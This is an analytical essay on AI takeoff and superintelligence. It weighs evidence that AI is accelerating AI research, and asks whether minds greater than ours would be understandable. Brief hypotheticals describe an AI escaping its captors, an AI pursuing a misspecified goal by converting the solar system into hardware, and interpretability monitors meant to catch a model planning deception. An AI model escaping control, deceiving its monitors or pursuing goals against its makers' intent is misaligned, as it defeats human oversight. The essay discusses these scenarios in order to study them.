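By this test, Moore's law favours acceleration much more than Thorstad's use of it suggests. Over about four decades, the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the density of chips doubled roughly twenty times. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, and Davidson and colleagues get a similar figure from the price of computing. Ideas did become harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop in which chips supplied the researchers. The figure covers all research inputs, including laboratories and equipment, so increasing thinking alone would have a smaller effect, and returns could fall as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues therefore give the chip technology loop only a 65% chance of sustaining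 acceleration alone, and about 75% in combination with software.

Chip production is simpler. If robots can build more robots and everything those robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. That alone gives exponential growth, and any improvement in robot design adds to it. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 80% for this loop and 90% for all three together. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

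They answer the objection about physical limits by estimating how far away the limits are. They think better software could increase "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for how efficiently software uses it) by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times. Chip technology might add six more orders of magnitude and chip production another five. But in recent years, a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about a thousandfold increase. At that rate, ten trillion times more effective compute would bring only about four such steps, which is another form of Thorstad's point about linear gains. These steps would arrive at regular intervals if p is 1, and would come faster and faster only if p is above 1.

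The answer to his point about bottlenecks is weaker. The software loop would be the fastest, but it has to run on existing chips, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. A thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one small computer would spend much of their time waiting. The chip loops would relieve this shortage, but they have long delays.

### Growth modes and doubling times

Although Hanson doubts that a self-improving machine would run away, he does not expect growth to stay at its current rate. He describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each roughly exponential. By his estimates, the economy of hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, the economy of farmers about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. The two transitions thus raised the growth rate nearly 300-fold and 60-fold. Another step of similar size would cut the doubling time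 to between three weeks and three months.

Hanson considered this only weak evidence that a new mode is coming, and two transitions are a very small sample. Still, they show that growth rates can rise enormously without becoming infinite, because p returns to about 1 after each transition. Von Foerster's group described much the same past with a single hyperbolic curve, which implies that growth should already have exploded. If growth instead follows a sequence of modes, it can stay steady for a long time and then change with little warning in the growth figures.

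In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise test for "slow takeoff". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, output takes a little over twenty years to double. Takeoff would be fast if output went straight from that rate to doubling in one year. A slow takeoff would first include four years of growth at roughly 19% a year, which is faster than the world economy has grown in living memory.

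The curve with p = 2 passes this test as a slow takeoff. In the table above, x doubles between year 2 and year 6 and does not double within a single year until years 8 to 9. Growth can therefore be "slow" in Christiano's sense even if it is heading for infinity. A hyperbolic curve gives the world the warning that the test checks for, but the test does not measure how extreme the growth eventually becomes. A sudden switch from one of Hanson's modes to the next might fail the test but lead to much less growth in the end.

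### How much AI speeds up AI research

Until recently, the evidence on whether the software loop had begun came from surveys and small experiments, which disagreed widely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compared several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. A METR study had found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey from April gave an average of four times. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, settled on a factor of two.

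The best evidence now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

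The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible explanations include that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

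METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR took no payment and was free to disclose that the redactions existed, so there is some reason to trust its judgment, but outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

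*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". One indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

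Some outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In response to METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which roughly matches crediting AI with four-fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

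They then asked when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
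| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it includes the feedback loop, which the simple extrapolations of taste, staff estimates and automation leave out. If the model must also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the date moves later. Overall, the authors all think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

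The methods agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them use data from one company and several depend directly on METR's report. The group's views have also swung a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its December 2025 model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They now think the AI-driven part of the acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. It is sensible to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but one that has moved this far in a year could easily move again.

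### What still slows the loop

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its report and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour when the supply of experiments is fixed. Cotra therefore calculates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to discover improvements two to three times as fast.

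Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. To hold a doubled pace, AI's help must keep growing, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as fast. The two numbers are close, but both are rough. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the real speed-up of labour at only about 1.55 times and estimated that a fourfold speed-up would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Either labour sped up enormously in half a year, or at least one of these estimates is far wrong.

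Cotra's calculation in effect describes diminishing returns, which partly supports Hanson and Thorstad. An enormous increase in researchers' speed has only doubled progress. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra warns that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in deciding between the two views.

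People also still do some of the research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". The growth equation in its pure form describes research done entirely by AI, so any estimate of p from today's data reflects both human and machine research.

A doubling of the growth rate between one period and the next is equally consistent with a step up to a new steady pace, as in Hanson's modes, and with the early part of a hyperbolic curve. Only a longer series of measurements could distinguish them, by showing whether the rate keeps rising as AI does more of the research. But METR notes that AI models are close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,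 2026) warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.

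## Whether a greater intelligence would be beyond human understanding

Growth curves can at best show when AI might overtake people, not what it would do afterwards. Some writers make the unpredictability claim, that people cannot foresee or understand what happens after superintelligence exists. In his 1993 essay, Vinge described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

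As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Minds form a ranking, from less intelligent to more intelligent.
2. A mind cannot understand another that ranks far above it.
3. Technology will produce minds that rank as far above humans as humans rank above goldfish.

If all three are true, people will understand the new minds about as well as a goldfish understands its owner. How well people could understand them depends largely on how the new minds would be superior, and Vinge drew a distinction between kinds of superiority that is still useful.

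### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it thinks as a person does, only faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would give the prisoner almost two years to plan an escape, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find one. Such a mind would be a formidable opponent, but people could understand it because each of its thoughts would be one that a person could have had. Someone with a record of those thoughts would mainly need time to follow them.

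Strong superhumanity would require more than speed. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take just under nine hours, but the dog would presumably still not understand what humans can. Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. His main suggestion was that such minds could communicate much faster than speech allows and could copy or merge parts of themselves, so a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem.

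The claim that a greater intelligence would be unpredictable depends on strong superhumanity, and Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence were based only on the weak kind. The example of the dog shows that speed cannot make up for an ability that a mind lacks altogether, but it does not show that humans lack such an ability, or that there is a further one to acquire. Max More, who used the same example in the 1998 discussion, expected weak superhumanity to follow easily from human-level AI. He doubted that the strong kind would, because human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not found a way to raise it much.

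### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligences can be ranked from lower to higher. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he compares this ranking with the old picture of evolution as a ladder that leads from fish through reptiles and mammals to humans. Every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in the correct order, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and each animal has its own mixture. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is poor at much else. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a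 meaningless concept.

Today's AI gives him some support. Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Ten years before Kelly's essay, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a way to combine many abilities into one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

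Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that acts, and μ is an environment, such as a maze, a game or a market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could generate the environment. The formula adds up these expected rewards over all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 has a weight of about one millionth.

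Similarly, running and throwing are different abilities, but the decathlon's points table still produces a winner. Kelly is therefore wrong to infer that a single scale is meaningless merely because there are many dimensions. He could reply that the winner depends on the points table, and the mathematics supports him. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can change the ranking almost without limit. They also proved that no agent beats another across all computable environments, because some odd environment always rewards the apparently worse one.

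The unpredictability claim does not need a universal scale of intelligence, though. One mind can exceed another on every dimension that matters for some purpose, and then it makes no difference how those dimensions are weighted. People are no better than squirrels at remembering where acorns are buried, but they are better at everything that decides whether a wood becomes a car park. If an AI exceeded people at science, planning, persuasion and engineering, it would matter little that people were still better at recognising smells.

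Kelly doubts that one mind could do this. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialised minds at each task. This is a good argument about minds of a fixed size, but a large data centre can run many specialised programs at once, and a mind with a thousand times the resources of another might beat it at everything despite making trade-offs.

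Even if Kelly is right about the ladder, the new minds could be hard to understand. He thinks AI's main value will be that it thinks differently from people, and calls it "alien intelligence". His list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and has a logic people cannot understand. A mind could baffle us because it thinks differently, even if it does not rank above us. Kelly's criticism therefore weakens the comparison with goldfish more than the conclusion that people could not understand such minds.

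### Whether humans have crossed a threshold

Hanson accepted in 1998 that minds much more capable than ours might appear, but argued that people would be able to understand them. He thought a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot understand anything abstractly, and that the size of the gap in intelligence matters little. In his view, humans crossed a threshold when they acquired general language, perhaps through the demands of life in large tribes, and can now describe things they have never met, including other kinds of mind. He also pointed out that people had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious study.

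He drew a parallel with the sharp distinction between general and restricted systems in the theory of computation. A pocket calculator can only do the sums its makers built in, but a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time. On this view, the fast dog is like the calculator, and a person is like a slow general-purpose computer. If so, people would be slower than a superintelligence but could still understand its ideas.

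The condition about memory and time is serious. Kelly raises it against people who expect silicon to reproduce human thought, but it also applies to Hanson's parallel. An explanation that takes ten thousand years to read is as useless to a person as one in a language nobody can learn. Carrying out a program's steps is also different from understanding it. For example, a clerk with a pencil could work through a chess program's calculations for centuries without learning anything about chess.

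Hanson answered that humanity as a whole does not share the limits of one brain. Groups of people already manage systems that no member understands completely. Damien Sullivan made the same observation in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), by Finney, Hanson, Vinge and others, giving the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel as examples. Working in groups helps with problems that people can divide into parts, but it would help less with an idea that someone has to hold in mind all at once.

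Finney argued that people might correctly draw some simple conclusions about how posthumans will behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He was responding to the common claim that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects do not understand people, but Finney thought the fair test was whether they can predict people in as much detail as they deal with the rest of their world. By that standard, insects do fairly well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including some people who would have tried to catch it, and lice, fleas and cockroaches live off humans with great success.

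This is a good argument against total ignorance, but insects had help from natural selection that people may not have. It fitted their behaviour to large animals over millions of years by killing the ones that reacted badly. Insects often fail when people do something new. A cockroach runs from footsteps but eats poisoned bait, because its ancestors never encountered sugar set out to kill them. Some cockroach populations have since evolved a dislike of glucose, but only after the bait had killed a great many. People facing their first superintelligence would have no such history and would have to reason the answer out, which brings the dispute back to Hanson's threshold.

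### How far Vinge gave way

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that any mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. His doubts rested partly on guesses about superhumans, especially the guess that they would resemble networks of computers. He defended only the milder claim in his two-point definition, though his intuition still favoured the stronger one.

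Vinge also described a superhuman that people might find fairly easy to imagine. The conscious part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it, and the same might be true of a greater mind. The part that made decisions might then be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition from an enormous amount of unconscious work. He said he had found this more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

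Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and thought the main remaining disagreement was about time. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technical progress. Vinge was suggesting that this much change might take only a few years.

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the singularity is a horizon that moves away as people approach it, because people who improve their own minds can also see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way. He still preferred "singularity" because he thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also compared it to the growth of an embryo into a child, since calling the child an enhanced embryo would miss most of what had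 happened. Vinge thus conceded that he could not prove the strong claim, but he still expected something close to it.

### Preparing for the unpredictable

The strong claim is that people cannot know anything about the world after the Singularity, not just that they know little about it. Bostrom objected that if this were true, preparation would be pointless, because nobody could tell which present actions would help the Singularity go well.

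This shows that a person cannot consistently hold the strong claim and also recommend precautions. The claim could still be true, because the world may contain dangers that no one can prepare for. Vinge came close to both holding the claim and recommending precautions. When Hanson asked him to rebuke fans who used "unknowable" to end discussions, Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

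Bostrom offered better evidence against the strong claim that a greater intelligence would be beyond human understanding by making predictions about one. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to follow some of the rules of economics. More generally, he argued that people who know a powerful mind's goals can predict something about the outcome, even if they cannot predict the steps leading to it. Since people will build the first superintelligence, they may be able to choose its goals.

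The method is weakest at its last step. Bostrom acknowledged that a mistake could leave a superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend, and in that case the method would predict the wrong world. Williams recalls an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. The person who set the task knew the goal but did not foresee the result. Bostrom could foresee it only because he also considered what a mind with that goal and no others would be willing to do.

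### Four kinds of understanding

"Understanding" a mind can mean at least four different things, and a chess player facing a much stronger program understands it much better in some of these senses than in others.

A player facing a much stronger program can predict with great confidence that she will lose, and the better the program, the surer she can be. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points a game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.09, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.01, or one point in a hundred games.

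A chess player facing a much stronger program cannot predict most of its moves, though she may foresee an obvious recapture. For chess, the strong Event Horizon claim, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Deep Blue, is therefore true almost by definition, but it has no bearing on whether she can predict the result of the game.

She can often follow an explanation after the game. The program sacrifices a knight for no apparent reason, then shows her how any attempt to keep the knight would lose her the queen. In other positions she will find no explanation simple enough to hold in her mind. Computers have solved every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A strong player can check that each move obeys the rules and knows from the database that it is correct, but for long stretches nobody can explain what the moves are for.

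Some knowledge of this sort can still be taught. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They turned these ideas into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters. All four solved more positions of the same types after studying AlphaZero's choices. The study had only four players and no control group, but the result is what one would expect if Hanson's threshold exists, because the grandmasters could learn to use ideas they would never have invented under test conditions.

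Finally, she does not know what it is like to be the program, if it is like anything. But the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that we don't know what it is like to be a bat either, and bats are less intelligent than we are. Bostrom allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish, but pointed out that we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

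Vinge's claim that people must discard their old models of the future holds only if they cannot predict outcomes. People could still forecast a good deal despite the other failures. The chess player can predict the outcome only because she knows that the program's makers built it to win and because the rules never change. She would be much less confident about a program whose aim she did not know, even if it played badly. Much of the difficulty of predicting a superintelligence may therefore come from uncertainty about its aims, and greater intelligence would make that uncertainty more dangerous but would not cause it.

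### The proofs of November 2026

Until recently, people could test these ideas only on games. In November 2026, AI proved two famous statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so people can now ask which kinds of understanding they have when a machine does something at the limit of human thought.

The older of the two is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, under the hypothesis, all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If true, this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that errors stay comparably small however far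 one counts.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions. He released it without an accompanying paper, as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof on four criteria. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independently written programs checked the logic, and two of these have themselves been proved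 unable to accept a false argument, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

People could therefore be sure that the theorem was true before anyone could explain it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself did not keep up with all of the proof, writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, and that this one is not. They identify a real loss of explanation, but the hypothesis is true whether or not the 17 million lines count as a proof.

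The evidence so far suggests that the proof is more a product of weak superhumanity than of strong superhumanity. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, a person would need about sixteen years to read the original. The obstacle is its length, some of which was deliberate. Alpöge first put the written version at more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke, that the true figure was 60,000, and that most of it was probably unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Someone could read that in under a month at the same speed, although the lines are probably denser. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

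The content also looks more familiar than many people expected. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new type was necessary. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching much further than a person could. Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that he generated his analysis automatically, so this is not strong evidence. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a similar impression from the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A mind that combined everything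 human number theorists had written would be using ideas that people already have, though no person could combine them all.

Mathematicians have begun to work out an explanation of the proof. Within two days, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them, and so far their full proofs exist only in the Lean code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* is an interview with a Cambridge mathematician whose talk on the proof drew nearly more people than the lecture theatre could hold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects extracting the proof's ideas to take years.

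A proof that few people fully understand would not be unusual. The classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians completed without AI, fills more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors, and few people have ever understood all of it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but professionals later understood it and began to play in similar ways. If the comparison holds, mathematicians will come to understand the proof and it will end up in textbooks. If in ten years they can still say only that the code compiles, the case for strong superhumanity will be much better.

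People had long expected, correctly, that the hypothesis was true, and computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception. But people were badly wrong about when a proof would arrive. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for one that people and AI would find together, and Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. They failed to predict how fast AI would improve, but nobody was baffled by what the AI was trying to do.

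On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. It can be illustrated with two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the grid's rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with twenty rows and columns, both formulas add or subtract about 2.4 quintillion products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires cannot stay within any fixed power of the grid's size as the grid grows.

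Both proofs have versions in Lean. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". He could judge its importance that quickly because the field had spent decades working out what would follow from it. Understanding a statement and its consequences differs from understanding its proof, and is more useful for many purposes.

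These checks worked because mathematics let people write down exactly what they wanted to know, in a language with fixed rules, before the AI produced its answer. The checking programs are also small enough for people to understand. Together, these conditions let a limited mind rely safely on a greater one. There is no Lean statement for "this economic policy will make people better off", so a superintelligence's advice on such matters could be as hard to follow as the Riemann proof, with no program to check it.

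### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the model itself rather than what it produces, such as a proof. They try to work out from the numbers inside a neural network what it is doing and why. If they could explain a model completely, it would hardly matter whether anyone could follow its individual answers, since people could examine the process that led to them.

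Fully explaining how a neural network works has proved difficult, and researchers are a long way from doing it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team was shifting its focus from that goal to safety work that could produce results within eighteen months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already runs some product monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

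People cannot fully explain even the models they have built, but this is weak evidence for Vinge's view that greater intelligence itself creates a barrier to understanding. Complicated mechanisms that no one designed part by part are hard to explain whether the mind they produce is more or less intelligent than ours. By 1986 biologists had mapped the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons, and they still cannot derive all of its behaviour from the map, even though the worm is far less intelligent than we are.

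The shift in priorities also fits Finney's argument about insects. A monitor can work without a complete theory of the model if it detects the few things that matter to the people relying on it, such as whether the model is planning to deceive them. But a translation of the model's thoughts into text may read well and still leave out the real reason for an action. A chess player can test the program's explanation by playing out the moves, while a person reading a summary of a model's thoughts often has no equally direct test.

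## Evolutionary arguments for another leap

Vinge could not prove that superhuman minds would be beyond people, but he expected a change about as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. That comparison suggests that intelligence, having leapt ahead once, could perhaps do so again, and several writers have developed versions of this argument. Kurzweil instead thinks the same history shows a smooth acceleration that the Singularity will continue. All of them infer what may happen to machines from what happened to living things, so it helps to know when such inferences work.

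### When an analogy is evidence

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to infer that living creatures might inhabit them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of a very weak argument. It also describes a much better one from the 1930s, when the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and it did.

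The philosopher Mary Hesse explained the difference by separating two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the two cases, such as both planets having moons. Vertical relations hold within a single case, as when a drug's action on the nerves causes both a curled tail and relief from pain. Reid had plenty of likenesses but little reason to think they made the Earth habitable. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from Hesse's principle that causes must connect the known similarities to the one being inferred.

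Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, turns this into two tests. The original case must contain a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. A critical difference between the cases defeats the argument. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* argues that words such as "critical" and "relevant" are vague, and that Bartha does not explain how to combine his criteria into a precise conclusion. The criticism is fair, and much of the dispute about AI and evolution concerns which differences are critical.

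Even a good analogy may only justify further investigation. Darwin thought the breeding of farm animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then spent years checking whether it explained the facts.

### Thinking as a faster kind of trial and error

Vinge wrote in 1993 that the evolutionary past was the best analogy he could see for what greater intelligence would do to progress. His argument has four steps:

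1. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the real world, which takes generations.
2. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster, because they can try things out in their heads.
3. Computers will run such trials much faster than heads do.
4. Progress will therefore enter a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

This comparison passes Hesse's test better than most comparisons between AI and evolution because it includes a cause. If the climate cools, a population of animals may need hundreds of generations to evolve thicker fur, while a person can imagine the coming winter and make a coat. The person is faster because a mistake made in the imagination wastes a few seconds and kills nobody.

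But other animals do this too. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, brain cells that normally fire when it is in particular places can fire in sequence, as if the rat were running down one arm and then the other. Since some animals can try things out in their heads but haven't developed technology like ours, something else must explain much of the gap between them and us.

The two changes Vinge compares also differ. Humans gained speed by running trials in a model of the world instead of in the world itself. A computer that runs the same model faster just speeds up trials that already happen in a model, and by Vinge's definition a mind that is just faster is only weakly superhuman. Yudkowsky (2013) similarly observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons.

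A fast simulation is also useful only if it is accurate. Vinge's argument works very well in mathematics, where the rules define the system completely. In medicine, nobody can yet simulate a patient accurately enough to replace a five-year drug trial. A faster computer would not make the simulation more accurate unless it helped researchers build a better model.

### Whether evolution shows that intelligence is easy to make

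In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people can probably produce it too "before long", by which he means within centuries. Engineers should be faster than evolution was because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead.

This takes the argument only as far as human-level AI. To go further, Chalmers assumes that engineers will probably use a method they can extend. People can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, whereas getting better at biological reproduction does not produce more intelligent children. To get from slightly superhuman machines to superintelligence, he also needs a "proportionality thesis", which holds that a more intelligent designer can design a proportionately more intelligent system. Evolution offers no support for this thesis, because no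 species has redesigned its own brain. The case for it depends on the evidence about diminishing returns to research.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a problem with the evolutionary premise. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. On either hypothesis, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because planets without intelligence have nobody to look. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore doesn't by itself show that it was likely to evolve.

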